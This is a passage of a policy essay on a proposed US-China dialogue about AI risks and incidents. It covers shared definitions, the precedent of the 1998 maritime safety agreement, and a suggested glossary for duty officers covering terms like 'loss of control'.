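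Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would avoid this problem by having officials write the definitions themselves. They propose a standing dialogue between the governments, with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups. It would first develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, and would also set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Some of the people who had debated a term would then be there when a message using it arrived.

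A proposed model for an AI dialogue is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. It has lasted for decades despite strained relations, but China cancelled a round of talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. An AI dialogue would probably have similar interruptions.

In the meantime, the experts could write a one-page guide for the duty officers and interpreters, listing the few words most likely to be misunderstood and a question to ask about each. For 失控 ("loss of control"), they could explain that the speaker may mean a faulty robot, a runaway agent or leaked weapons knowledge, and have the officer ask whether anything is still running and who can stop it.
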